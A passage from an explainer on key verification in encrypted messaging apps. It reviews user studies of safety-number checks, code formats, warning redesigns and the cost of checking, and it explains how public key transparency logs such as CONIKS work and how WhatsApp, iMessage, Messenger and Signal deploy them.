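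Finding the check is a separate problem, even for people who know what they want. In ChatSecure, a menu item called "Fingerprint" opened the QR code, while the actual fingerprint, a string of letters and digits, was somewhere else. Assal and colleagues report that every participant had trouble finding the QR code because of this. Among Schröder and colleagues' students, five of the eight who knew or suspected that they had not verified Bob named a man-in-the-middle attack as the explanation, so they understood the threat but still could not carry out the check. Designers can fix bad labels and buried menus without teaching anyone cryptography, and later redesigns of Signal made the check much easier to find, though it is still optional. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes the automatic version that Signal introduced in August 2026, and even that starts from a button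 on the "View Safety Number" screen.

Even without these three causes, people might still skip the check. *Why I Can't Authenticate* (2023) describes a diary that its first author, a security researcher, kept while trying to perform these ceremonies for five months. The obstacles in the diary included forgetfulness and social awkwardness.

### How the steps multiply

To stop an attack on an existing conversation, at least one of the two people must complete five steps in a row. The table's success rate for each step is invented for illustration and applies only to people who completed the earlier steps.

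| Step | Illustrative success rate | Share of users still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and understands the warning that a key has changed | 50% | 50% |
| Finds the check | 30% | 15% |
| Completes it correctly | 80% | 12% |
| Understands what a mismatch means | 50% | 6% |
| Stops using the conversation | 70% | 4.2% |

None of these rates is extremely low on its own, but when they are combined, about 24 of every 25 users stay in the conversation with the attacker. Making the check perfectly easy to find and complete would raise the share who leave to only 17.5%, because people would still miss the warning, misread the mismatch or carry on regardless. An attack on a new conversation triggers no warning, so users have to decide to check without being prompted. If one in ten does so and the other rates stay the same, 0.84% of users leave the conversation.

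Schröder and colleagues' experiment provides a real sequence to compare with these numbers. Of 28 computer science students whose instructions told them to verify, 20 reached the keys, seven compared them and three concluded that there was an attack. That left 11% of the students before the last step.

Even when few people complete the safety check, they can still give the rest some protection. Suppose each conversation has an independent 4.2% chance that someone will stop an attack. If a company tapped 100 conversations, the chance that at least one user would catch it would be about 99%. An attacker targeting a single journalist would succeed 96% of the time. The safety check therefore deters mass surveillance far better than it protects a chosen target. No such attack on the key server of a major messaging app had come to light by 2021. But deterrence also depends on users reporting what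 they find. When asked what they would do after the simulated attack, 11 of the 28 students said they would uninstall the app, and three said they would tell its developers.

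## How well people compare codes, images and voices

The worked example of an attacked conversation assumed that 80% of the people who find the check complete it correctly. In experiments, people have caught between 28% and 97% of simulated attacks, depending on the code's format, its length and how closely the false code resembled the true one.

### Digits, words and sentences

In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) had 1,047 people compare codes on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person saw a business card beside a picture of a phone and said whether their codes matched. Every code represented 112 bits, whatever its format. Forty comparisons per person counted toward the results, and four of those were attacks, in which the two codes matched at the beginning and end, where people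 look most carefully, but differed in 32 bits in the middle.

| Format | What people compared | Attacks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | Digits and the letters A to F | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| Base32 | A wider mix of letters and digits | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds |
| Numeric | Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| PGP word list | Fourteen unrelated words | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds |
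| Peerio word list | About nine unrelated words | 5.7% | 8.7 seconds |
| Generated sentences | Two short sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

The sentences come from a program that turns the key into grammatical nonsense, such as "That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer." They beat every other format except the Peerio list by a statistically significant margin. Participants also rated them the easiest to use. However, both people need to read the same language, whereas digits work almost anywhere. Peerio's list was faster than PGP's because it has more words to choose from, so each word encodes more of the key and the code needs fewer words.

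Hexadecimal, the traditional format for PGP and SSH, did worst. In a second experiment with 400 people, splitting it into groups of different sizes made no measurable difference to how many attacks people missed.

All these error rates come from people who finished the task. Another 931 started it and gave up, mostly after the first few comparisons, even though they were there to earn money. Dechand and colleagues noticed in a trial run that frequent attacks made people more alert, so they cut the number of attacks to four.

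### Pictures that look alike

A picture takes less effort to compare than a row of digits. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested eight formats, some of them graphical, on 661 people under a simulated attack. Participants missed 6% of attacks with the best arrangement and 72% with the worst. They did badly when asked to pick the matching code from a list, as in Kainda's study of device pairing. Pictures were quick and intuitive to compare, but some kinds were much safer than others.

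Vash, which draws abstract patterns of overlapping shapes and colours, was one of the better kinds of image. *Human Distinguishable Visual Key Fingerprints* (Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar, 2020) reports that attacks on Vash succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 35% for 48-digit codes in the same experiment.

Two different keys can produce pictures that people can't tell apart. Azimpourkivi and colleagues generated 10,000 random Vash pictures, which make about 50 million pairs, and used software to pick out the pairs most likely to look the same. It found 150, and people confirmed 24 of them, or about one in every two million of the original pairs. If the look-alikes are spread fairly evenly, an attacker would need about two million tries to find a picture that passes for Bob's, about twice as many as to match a six-digit fingerprint exactly.

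Azimpourkivi and colleagues trained a neural network to draw landscapes that differ visibly whenever the keys differ. The same test on 10,000 of its pictures produced one suspected look-alike pair, which people could tell apart. They then simulated a much stronger attacker, whose keys differed from the victim's in only one of 123 bits. Among 123 million such pairs, the software flagged 121, and people confirmed two. These are good results, but the attacker in these tests relied on the researchers' own model of human eyesight, and someone with a better model might find more look-alikes. Landscapes also can't be compared over the phone or by blind users, which is why Dechand and colleagues studied only text.

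### Twenty, forty and sixty digits

Turner and colleagues varied the length of the code while keeping its format the same, which none of the experiments above did. Their codes were laid out like Signal's, with one, two or three lines of 20 digits each. They recruited 186 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 162. Each person saw codes of one length and judged whether the codes in 20 pairs matched, with each pair shown on two simulated phones side by side. Twelve pairs were identical, four were random, and four were near matches that differed in only one group of five digits.

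Participants accepted 13.2% of the near matches when codes had 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60. Only the difference between the shortest and longest codes was statistically significant. False rejections were rare, at 0.9%, 2.7% and 2.0%, and showed no clear trend.

The times suggest that people read codes from the beginning and stop at the first difference they notice. With 60 digits, the median was 10.7 seconds for identical codes, 8.9 for near matches and 3.4 for random pairs. Random pairs, which almost always differ in the first group, took about the same time at every length. In the 60-digit near matches, the wrong group was the seventh of twelve. If reading time rose evenly with each group, someone who stopped there would take about 7.4 seconds. The actual median lies between this and the time for a full reading, which fits a mixture of people who saw the difference and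 people who missed it.

Stopping at a difference is sensible, since one wrong digit is enough to reject a code. Errors happen when people miss a difference. Turner and colleagues placed the wrong group just after the midpoint because earlier research, including an eye-tracking study, had found that people pay the most attention to the start of a string and less as they read on.

The 43.5% is also an average over people who performed very differently. Of the 54 participants who compared 60 digits, 21 caught all four near matches and 17 caught none. Those 17 made 68 of the 94 errors. They rejected all the random pairs, so they must have looked at some of the digits, probably the first few. An attacker who repeatedly tried near matches would fool some people nearly every time and others hardly ever.

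As the codes got longer, the mismatched pairs also became more alike, because one wrong group of five digits is a quarter of a 20-digit code but only a twelfth of a 60-digit one. A larger difference may help to explain why Dechand and colleagues' participants missed just 6.3% of attacks on 34-digit codes, since the attacker there got more than a quarter of the code wrong. Turner and colleagues suggest instead that those participants were unusually attentive, and both explanations could be true.

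### What a near match costs

From these results, Turner and colleagues conclude that Signal's safety number provides about 96 bits of security instead of the intended 112. An attacker needs about 2¹¹² hash computations to produce an exact match, but only about 2⁹⁵ to produce a near match that fools people more than 40% of the time.

The arithmetic is right, but the error rates are misleading on their own because a near match to a long code takes far more computation to find than one to a short code. The table includes the repeated hashing that Signal and WhatsApp use, on the assumption that shorter codes would use it too.

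| Length | Work for a near match | Near matches accepted | Work for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 2²⁹ | 13.2% | 2⁴⁶ |
| 40 digits | 2⁶² | 30.9% | 2⁷⁹ |
| 60 digits | 2⁹⁵ | 43.5% | 2¹¹² |

A machine that computes a trillion hashes a second would find a near match to a 20-digit code in less than a thousandth of a second. For a 40-digit code, it would need about six weeks to have an even chance of finding one. For a 60-digit code, a million such machines would need more than a thousand years, and the near match would fool the one person it targeted less than half the time.

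A fair comparison of codes assumes the same attacker for each. An attacker who can perform 2⁶² computations can match a 20-digit code exactly, so even a perfect reader would accept it. Against 60 digits, the same effort leaves three of the six groups in Bob's half wrong. Turner and colleagues did not test such a crude match, which would presumably fool fewer people than a near match, though perhaps not many fewer. The 35% that Tan and colleagues found for 48 digits was for an attacker assumed to have only 2⁶⁰ attempts.

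A full man-in-the-middle attack is even harder for the attacker, because both phones hold a false key and the two screens differ in both halves of the number. The attacker needs a near match for each half, which leaves at least two wrong groups for people to find. Turner and colleagues' pairs differed in only one half, as they would if an attacker impersonated only one of the two friends.

A 60-digit code therefore remains much stronger than a shorter fingerprint, even though people read it less reliably. The more practical risk is that some people accept codes that hardly resemble each other, because an attacker can exploit this without any computing. Turner and colleagues excluded 22 participants, about 12% of those who finished, for accepting at least one random pair. Some of them were probably hurrying to collect their two dollars, but people also hurry through security checks that delay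 a conversation.

### Two apps on one phone

In most experiments, the two codes sit side by side, but friends in different cities usually have to compare a code in one app with a code that arrived in another, on the same small screen. Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, had 25 university students make both kinds of comparison. The students knew about the risk, and the researchers asked them to check carefully.

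When the students sat next to the experimenter, they accepted 2.7% of false numeric codes and rejected no genuine ones. When the experimenter sent WhatsApp's 60 digits in a text message, they accepted 39.7% of false codes and rejected 22.9% of genuine ones. They had to memorise part of the number, switch apps, compare it and switch back, which several of them called frustrating. Error rates for Telegram's picture codes also rose at a distance, from 2.7% to 13% for false acceptances and from zero to 18.9% for false rejections.

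Students accepted even completely different codes 7.1% of the time when the codes came by text, and 12.8% of the time when the experimenter read them aloud during a Viber call. With 25 students, that is only about two and three people, so the exact rates are uncertain. But these students accepted codes in which nearly every digit was wrong, and a longer code would not have helped them.

Two friends can each check the other's code, and Shirvanian and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse. If each accepts a false code 40% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, and that person may keep sending messages that the attacker can read. But a friend who notices the mismatch can warn the other. If that always happens, the attacker must fool both friends, and the chance of that is 16%.

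The simplest remedy is to spare users from reading the codes. Shirvanian and colleagues suggest showing both apps on a split screen, but they did not test this. Soon after their experiment, Signal introduced a feature that lets a user copy the code from a message and have the app compare it. The user no longer has to remember the code, but it must still arrive by a route that the attacker cannot alter. When two people meet, their phones can compare QR codes. The only error in the study's QR trials came from a student who reported a match after the app had shown a mismatch.

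### Reading aloud

If one person reads a code aloud, the other can check it on screen without switching between apps. In *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints* (Livsey, Petrie and colleagues, 2021), 62 participants each checked 20 five-word codes by eye and 20 against a recorded voice. Two codes in each set were attacks, in which the third and fourth words were wrong.

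Correct decisions took about six seconds either way. Participants typically rejected one in 17 genuine codes when they listened and none when they compared by eye. Livsey and colleagues think that people misheard the list's many unfamiliar words. In Shirvanian and colleagues' study, students rejected no genuine codes when they listened to digits, which supports this explanation, although each student heard only two.

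The experiment is weak evidence about which method catches more attacks, because it included only two attacks per method, with two of the five words wrong, and participants spotted them easily. Participants found listening less effortful but were more confident comparing by eye, and they split almost evenly on which they would prefer. Although 94% used a secure messaging app, 82% had never compared a fingerprint before.

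### Recognising the voice

When someone reads a code aloud, the listener must also judge whether the voice belongs to the right person. Early internet calling apps depended on this judgment. Signal's private calls, for example, displayed two words, such as "quota holiness", for the callers to read to each other. An attacker has only one chance in 65,536 of making the words in this short authentication string match. If they don't match, the attacker's remaining option is to alter the audio, replacing Bob's spoken words with the ones on Alice's screen.

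As with Viber's guided call, the designers relied on this being too hard to do in a live conversation between people who know each other. That protection never extended to strangers, who don't know each other's voices.

In 2015, Shirvanian and Saxena tested codes of two to four words against attackers who tampered with the words, the voice or both. Shirvanian and colleagues report that participants accepted about 30% of the attacked sessions on average. That figure includes failures to notice a wrong word as well as a wrong voice, so it does not measure voice recognition alone.

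Digits are especially easy to fake from recordings because there are only ten of them, and a host who reads out one Zoom security code may speak them all. Alatawi and Saxena calculated how closely their rearranged digits resembled the original voice, which doesn't show how many people in a meeting would notice the fake. They point out that the impostor needs the false voice only while the code is read out. Once participants have accepted it, the impostor can switch to text chat and shared slides, where nobody expects to hear the host.

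A list of 65,536 words, like the one in Livsey and colleagues' study, gives some protection against recordings, since an attacker is unlikely to have recordings of the right five words. Voice cloning removes that protection because a cloned voice can say words its owner never recorded, so designers can no longer assume that a familiar voice is secure against attackers. The 2015 participants did not face clones made by today's AI models, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how many attacks would succeed now, and is probably too low.

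An AI agent lacks even this weak protection because it has no voice or face of its own. If the travel company's agent speaks to Maya, its voice is a software setting, and the company may use the same one for all its customers. An impostor can copy that voice or choose it from the same supplier's menu. After a year of calls, Maya may well recognise the voice, but she cannot tell from it which key the agent holds or who operates it.

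## Redesigned warnings and users who decide the check is not worth it

Better codes help only the people who reach the comparison screen, and in ordinary use few do. In 2018, researchers at Brigham Young University redesigned the check in Signal, whose source code is public, to make it hard to miss. A red bar appeared at the bottom of every unverified conversation. Tapping it let users choose to verify in person or by phone. For an in-person check, the app opened the camera to scan a QR code; for a phone check, it placed the call and displayed the number to compare. After a successful check, the bar turned blue and a tick appeared beside the contact's name.

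*Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared this version with the standard app. Thirty pairs of people took part, with no training and only a small bonus for behaving securely. The new version raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, according to *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!* (Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues, 2019). People also finished faster, but many were still unsure what the check was for. Someone who doesn't know its purpose may not know what to do when the codes differ.

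### Without the bonus

The 2019 study dropped the bonus to make the situation more realistic. In each of 21 pairs, one person played a parent and the other an adult child, who sent the parent a tax form through Signal. Of the 42 participants, 28 (67%) completed a check before the form went out. Ten never tried, and four chose the phone call but flipped the "Verified" switch without comparing anything. The lower rate suggests that the bonus accounted for some of the checking in 2018. However, the later app also offered a third way to check, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

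The third way was social authentication, which removes the need to reach the other person. The app posts each user's public key to their social media accounts. When Alice writes to Bob, her app fetches the key from his accounts and compares it with the one from Signal's server, and Alice only has to confirm that the profile on her screen is Bob's. To replace Bob's key unnoticed, an attacker would need to control Signal's server and all the accounts he has linked. (For the study, the researchers kept the keys on their own server, because getting each network's approval to post them proved too slow.)

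For social authentication, linking accounts took an average of two and a half minutes, and a check then took 34 seconds. Participants chose it as their favourite slightly more often than the QR code or the phone call, but trusted it least. A survey of 421 people found the same pattern. Many disliked the idea of relying on a social media company to protect a private conversation.

Their distrust was partly misplaced, since the method publishes only a public key, but the design has weaknesses. Most participants linked a single account, nearly always Facebook, so an attacker would need to compromise only one more company. An attacker could also present a fake profile with Bob's photograph, and Vaziripour and colleagues doubted that users would spot a clever fake.

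### A warning about holiday photos

Participants who handle tax forms or credit card numbers can tell that secrecy matters. In *Something isn’t secure, but I’m not sure how that translates*, Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019) chose duller tasks to see what people would do when they had little to hide. Pairs of participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, arranged a lunch over Signal and then discussed photos from an imaginary trip to Hawaii. Between the two tasks, the researchers simulated a man-in-the-middle attack by changing the keys.

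The study began with 45 pairs of participants using standard Signal. The app reacted to a changed key in three ways, depending on what the user had done before, and 15 pairs experienced each one. In one group, messages failed to send until the user dealt with a notice about a new safety number. In another, a blue banner appeared and the app asked for confirmation before sending. About half the participants in these two groups sensed a risk. In the third group, messages went through as usual beneath a line saying that the safety number had changed, and only four of 30 people sensed a risk.

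Some participants read that line as good news. One thought the app changed the number now and then to make hacking harder, and concluded, "Oh, it's doing its job." Eleven people turned on the switch that marks a contact as verified, and none of them understood it. Seven of the eleven were trying it out and didn't know that this would clear the warning. Five of the 45 pairs completed the check.

Wu and colleagues then rewrote the warnings. The line about safety numbers became "Signal recommends a privacy check". A new dialog explained what the check would require before users began, with the options "Get started" and "Not now". The app advised anyone who chose "Not now" to hold back sensitive information until they had done the check. New screens explained what a match or a mismatch meant, and buttons labelled "Match" and "No match" replaced the switch. Another 15 pairs tried this version.

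| | Standard Signal | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that completed the check | 5 of 45 (11%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Participants who sensed a risk | 33 of 90 (37%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Correct answers about the check's purpose | 4 of 25 (16%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Correct answers about what a match means | 7 of 26 (27%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Correct answers about what a mismatch means | 7 of 25 (28%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

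A rise from 5 in 45 pairs to 6 in 15 would happen by chance about one time in 50. But the redesign always interrupted the user, while a third of the original pairs saw only the quiet notice. If all five successful original pairs came from the two groups that Signal interrupted, the fair comparison is between 17% and 40%, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 11. The redesign probably helped, but how much is unclear. The figures for understanding cover only people who had seen the check and answered the question, so only eight of the 30 people who used the redesign showed that they knew what the check was for.

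Three more pairs completed the check incorrectly. In each, one person tapped "Match" without comparing the codes, saw a success message, and told their partner that the codes matched. One expected the button to start an automatic comparison, and the other two tapped it by accident. The codes were different, so the new success message reassured people who were under attack. A QR scan avoids this error because the app compares the codes for the user.

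Of the 20 people who sensed a risk in the redesigned app, only two said they would use the privacy check to address it. The rest said they would avoid sensitive topics, restrict the app's permissions or switch to another app. One proposed moving to a "secure" app such as Facebook Messenger, where encryption was still optional.

Wu and colleagues explain that the warning said someone might be reading people's messages but not how, and those who suspected Signal itself had little reason to rely on a feature inside it. The low number is also less bad than it looks, because the check only detects an attack, and people who keep secrets out of a suspect conversation are protecting themselves as long as the other app they choose is safer.

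### Deciding against the check

Participants who skipped the privacy check mostly said that the conversation was not sensitive or that the check was too much trouble. One asked, "How necessary is it?" Others objected to eavesdropping on principle, even when the conversation was about a fictional holiday. One said, "Even though it's only about fish, that's not really cool with me."

Whether users did the check depended on effort as well as attitude. While developing the redesign, Wu and colleagues had 223 people on Mechanical Turk try a simulated version, where one tap showed the result as if the user had made the comparison. About 60% chose to start the check. In the laboratory, where participants had to call or meet their partner, 40% of pairs completed it, or 60% if the three mistaken pairs are counted.

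The laboratory result is hard to apply to daily life. Some participants said the warning would have alarmed them if they had not assumed it was part of the study. A few ignored it because they were used to ignoring such notices. On the other hand, their partner was in the same building with nothing else to do, which made checking far easier than usual.

### Designs made with users

Another approach started from what people already do to establish trust. For *Exploring User-Centered Security Design for Usable Authentication Ceremonies*, Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz (2021) held workshops with ten users of messaging apps, explained the man-in-the-middle attack to them, and asked them to invent a defence. Nine of the ten immediately suggested something only the two friends in a conversation would know, such as a password or the answer to a personal question. Other ideas included pictures of each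 other and mutual friends who could vouch for a contact.

The researchers developed three of the ideas into designs that could resist an attack:

- A combination lock closes the conversation until both people enter the same code, which they must exchange by another route. The two apps confirm that the codes match without sending them.
- In the selfie design, each person photographs themselves making gestures that the app derives from the keys. With 32 possible gestures, each photo carries five bits of the fingerprint.
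- An identity card on the phone's screen contains the usual QR code, and friends show each other their cards when they meet.

The three designs went through two rounds of revision with 18 people and advice from a design expert. Then 131 people on Mechanical Turk each tried one of them or Signal's existing check. Usability scores ranged from 50 to 56 out of 100, with Signal at 52. Scores above 71 count as acceptable, so all four fell well short.

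Fassl and colleagues report that the combination lock improved on Signal's check in one respect, people's understanding of which attackers each would stop. The averages do not support this, since the lock scored 4.84 out of seven and Signal's check scored 4.81. The published gain of 0.29 equals the gap between the lock and the average of all four designs, two of which scored much lower. A design that matches people's intuitions may still be worth having, but this experiment gives no evidence that the lock works better than Signal's check.

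The lock does have one advantage that the scores could not reflect. Because the step is forced, nobody can put it off and forget it. But two people who have not yet exchanged a code cannot talk at all.

Participants in these sessions also raised worries that no screen layout can remove. Asking a friend to check keys might look like distrust. The friend might also ask why the check is needed or how it works, and the participant wouldn't know what to say.

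### Five months of trying

The diary behind *Why I Can't Authenticate* shows how these worries affect someone who knows exactly how the check works. Matthias Fassl, who had designed the prototypes above, set out in September 2021 to verify as many of his contacts as he could. In his thesis *Averting Security Theater* (2024), which reprints the study, he counts 69 diary entries, 17 successful checks and seven missed opportunities.

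Fassl usually found it harder to arrange the check than to compare the codes. He had to remember who needed checking, arrange to meet them, find a suitable moment and explain what he wanted. At a lunch, too many people were at the table. On a walk through a park, it seemed wrong to stop everyone and take out phones. He postponed the check during an evening at a bar and forgot about it until a month later. He asked some contacts to remind him, but none did. Meeting someone only to scan a code seemed absurd, and inviting a distant acquaintance to dinner for that purpose would have suggested that he wanted to be friends.

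When he did ask, most people agreed, but some became defensive, as if he had criticised their habits. A fellow security researcher questioned him so closely about whether such attacks were realistic that he felt his work was under attack. The easiest times to ask were at Christmas gatherings and when two people first exchanged phone numbers. A warning about a changed key prompted him to arrange a check only once in five months, and the key had changed because of a new phone.

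Fassl had more knowledge and motivation than almost any other user, and his research gave him an excuse to ask, but he still wrote, "I am glad that this study is over." His diary covers only one person, who describes himself as rather introverted, so it can't show how common these difficulties are.

### What a check costs

Ten years before Wu and colleagues' study, a researcher at Microsoft had argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the harm that advice prevents with the time it takes to follow. Advice is worthwhile only if

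cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and takes ten hours of each victim's time, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley argued that experts tend to compare the effort of following advice with the harm in the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens, and that experts treat users' time as if it had no value.

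Herley wrote about passwords, fraudulent websites and browser warnings, but the rule also applies to checking keys. Suppose two friends each get a new phone every three years, so one of their keys changes about every 18 months. If a check takes three minutes of each person's time, including arranging it, together they spend an average of four minutes a year on it. Fassl's experience suggests three minutes is optimistic. The table compares this time with the expected loss in three conversations, using invented figures for the chance and amount of harm.

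| Conversation | Chance of attack in a year | Harm if it succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends planning lunch | 1 in a million | 1 hour of annoyance | 0.004 seconds |
| A business negotiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours of lost work | 6 minutes |
| A journalist and a source | 1 in 100 | 20,000 hours, or about two years in prison | 200 hours |

The friends would be wasting their time. For the negotiators, the check is barely worth doing, and it isn't worth doing if it catches only half of all attacks. For the journalist's source, it is easily worth four minutes. Advice to check every contact is therefore too demanding for most people, although a few could be ruined if they never checked anyone.

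The argument has limits. Nobody knows how often attackers substitute keys, because a successful substitution goes unnoticed, so users can't estimate the chance any better than experts can. Most users have also never weighed whether the check is worth the effort, because they don't know it exists.

### Why almost every warning is false

New phones and reinstalled apps cause nearly all key changes, so a warning that appears only when a key changes rarely indicates an attack. Such a warning does seem to save users much of the effort of checking, since they can ignore the check the rest of the time.

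Suppose Alice has 30 contacts who each replace their phone every three years. She will see ten harmless warnings a year. If each of her conversations has a one in 100,000 chance of being attacked in a given year, she will see a warning caused by an attack about once in 3,300 years, after some 33,000 harmless ones. Even if attacks were a hundred times as common, they would cause only about one warning in 330. If Alice dismisses a warning unread because she assumes a contact has a new phone, she is almost certainly right about the phone.

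Users who compare the digits carefully can still make mistakes. If Alice compared them after every warning and wrongly rejected matching digits 2% of the time, the rate Turner and colleagues found, she would make about 670 such mistakes for every mismatch caused by an attack. She should compare the digits again before concluding that someone is spying on her, or scan a QR code instead.

People respond less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly without consequences, an effect called habituation. Herley cites research by Sunshine and colleagues on browsers' warnings about website certificates, the signed documents that tie a site to its key. In a survey of over 400 people, most ignored the warnings in a wide range of situations, and the researchers concluded that repeated false alarms had effectively trained them to do so. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants described the same habit,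 but each faced only one attack in a session of about 40 minutes, so the study can't show how people would treat the tenth key-change warning of the year or an AI agent's hundredth request for approval.

Herley estimated that practically all certificate warnings were false and found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. He also noted that criminals' sites rarely trigger the warnings, because criminals prefer using no certificate to using a faulty one that would set them off. A warning can therefore deter attackers even if it never catches one, so counting false alarms isn't enough to decide whether the warning is worth keeping. The false alarms do suggest that an app should not interrupt people for every new phone.

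### Raising compliance or informing choice

The 2018 redesign of Signal steered everyone towards completing the check. Wu and colleagues objected that this assumes every conversation is worth the effort. They counted their own redesign a success if people understood the risk and decided for themselves, even if they decided not to check.

In practice, their version was not neutral either, because it interrupted the conversation, recommended the check and presented both possible results as benefits. A couple of participants thought the message confirmed an attack, including one who thought that "someone was hacking my account". A fully informative warning would have to add that the contact has almost certainly got a new phone. A designer who values informed choice has to accept that fewer people would then check.

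Letting each user decide at the moment of the warning also has problems. The holiday photos may be harmless, but the same key will protect whatever the two people write next month. The decision also affects both people, and one may have much more to lose. These are good reasons to make the check easy to find later and to let users demand it for particular contacts, but weaker reasons to press everyone to do it now.

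Fassl draws a similar conclusion from the diary. He recommends that researchers focus on removing obstacles for knowledgeable people who face a specific threat, such as members of protest movements, instead of trying to educate everyone.

### What a few careful users do for everyone else

Herley's rule, applied to one conversation at a time, leaves out the protection that people who check give to everyone else.

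Suppose users correctly check one conversation in every 1,000 and report any mismatch. An attacker who substitutes keys at random in 700 conversations has about a 50% chance of exposure, and one who does so in 4,600 has a 99% chance. If each checked conversation takes users four minutes a year, the average across all 1,000 is about a quarter of a second each. By Herley's standard, that is very little effort for a defence against mass interception, though checking every conversation would take far too much.

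As Marlinspike argued, this works only if the attacker can't tell who checks. Someone must also believe the reports. People sometimes think matching codes differ, so a company could dismiss a single report as a mistake.

Mass interception can succeed anyway. In November 2018, Dutch police announced that they had decrypted 258,000 messages from IronChat, an encrypted messaging app. According to Fassl and colleagues, journalists found that the police had most likely replaced all the users' keys. Any two users could have discovered this by comparing keys, but either too few did, or those who did failed to warn the others in time.

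Careful strangers can't help a lone target such as the journalist's source, because the false keys appear in that conversation alone.

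## Replacing the manual check with public key logs

A false key can go unnoticed for years if only one person receives it. Key transparency is meant to prevent this. The messaging company keeps a public, append-only record of its users' keys, and a phone can require proof that any key it receives is in the record. A false key for Bob passes this check only if it is in the record, where Bob's own phone will find it.

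Bob's phone can also check his key more reliably than Alice's phone can. When his key changes, Alice's phone cannot distinguish a new handset from an attack, but Bob's phone generated his key and can detect one it did not generate.

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) shows how public key logs can replace the manual check for a service with billions of users. The goal is consistency, meaning that everyone who looks up a name gets the same key. The system does not confirm that a woman named Alice controls the key listed under "alice", because software has no practical way to do that.

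### A tree with four users

Suppose a provider has four users: Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. It hashes each user's name and key to make four entries, hashes the entries in pairs, and then hashes the two results together. The final value, called the root, depends on every entry, so a change to any key changes the root. The provider signs and publishes a new root at regular intervals, such as every hour. The hashes in the table are invented and have two characters instead of the usual 64.

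| Part of the tree | Honest tree | Tree with a false key for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's entry | 7c | 7c |
| Bob's entry | 19 | **d6** |
| Carol's entry | e4 | e4 |
| Dave's entry | 52 | 52 |
| Alice and Bob combined | a0 | **61** |
| Carol and Dave combined | 3f | 3f |
| Root | 8b | **f5** |

When Alice looks up Bob, the provider sends his key, the signed root and two other values from the tree, 7c and 3f. Her phone hashes Bob's name and key to get 19, hashes 7c with 19 to get a0, and hashes a0 with 3f to get 8b. This matches the signed root, so this is the key the provider committed to. Doubling the number of users adds one value to the proof, so a directory of four billion people needs about 32 values. Melara and colleagues calculated that a phone would download less than 20 kB a day to check its owner's entry.

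Now suppose the provider, or someone who has broken into its servers, wants Alice to use a false key for Bob.

- It can send her the false key and leave the tree alone. Her phone then calculates f5, which does not match the signed root of 8b, and rejects the key.
- It can put the false key in the tree and sign f5. Alice's phone accepts the key, but Bob's phone regularly looks up its own entry. It finds a key it never made or, if the provider sends the true key instead, a proof that leads to the wrong root.
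- It can sign both roots, and show f5 to Alice and 8b to Bob. Each phone's calculations work out, and the attack succeeds until someone compares the two roots.

Auditors guard against this last trick, known as a split view. An auditor signs only one root for each hour, and phones refuse a root without a recent signature from an auditor. If anyone finds two roots for the same hour, the provider's signatures on them prove that it cheated. Each root also includes a hash of the previous one, so the provider can never merge the two versions and has to keep showing Alice the false one forever.

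A provider might also insert the false key at two o'clock and restore the true one at three, hoping that Bob's phone is off during that hour. The log therefore has to include its past states. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft internet standard, does this with a second tree that contains all the roots so far. Suppose Bob's phone has stored one hash that covers the first four roots. When the fifth arrives, the phone hashes it with the stored value, and the result must equal the new hash for the whole log. If the provider has altered the second root since then, the two will differ. Once Bob's phone is back online, it can check the hours it missed.

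A provider can publish the tree without revealing its list of users. It stores each entry at a position that nobody else can calculate from the user's name, and publishes a cryptographic commitment in place of the key. McMillion (2026), in *Key Transparency Architecture*, notes that auditors can still count the changes and see roughly when each one happened.

### From CONIKS to four messaging services

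In a test, a CONIKS prototype server with ten million users took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries. The design relied on messaging companies to audit one another. Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (2022) objected in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* that there was no evidence that companies would do this or that outsiders would do it instead.

Two outside companies have since begun auditing these logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, started auditing WhatsApp's in 2024, as Meunier and Galicer describe in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) audits Signal's without payment, using software it wrote from scratch.

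WhatsApp launched its public key log in 2023. Its owner, Meta (2023), says the design builds on CONIKS and two later systems, SEEMless and Parakeet. Apple announced its own log for iMessage later that year, in *Advancing iMessage security*. Meta extended WhatsApp's system to Messenger in 2025 (*Key transparency comes to Messenger*), and Signal followed in August 2026.

| Service | Auditors | When the app checks a contact's key | Manual check that remains |
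|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Cloudflare | When the user opens the "verify security code" page | QR code or 60 digits |
| iMessage | Apple itself, at launch | When the user sends a message, if both people have turned the feature on | Short code |
| Messenger | Cloudflare | The app offers an automatic check in one-to-one chats | Comparison of keys |
| Signal | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits | When the user taps "Verify automatically" | QR code or 60 digits |

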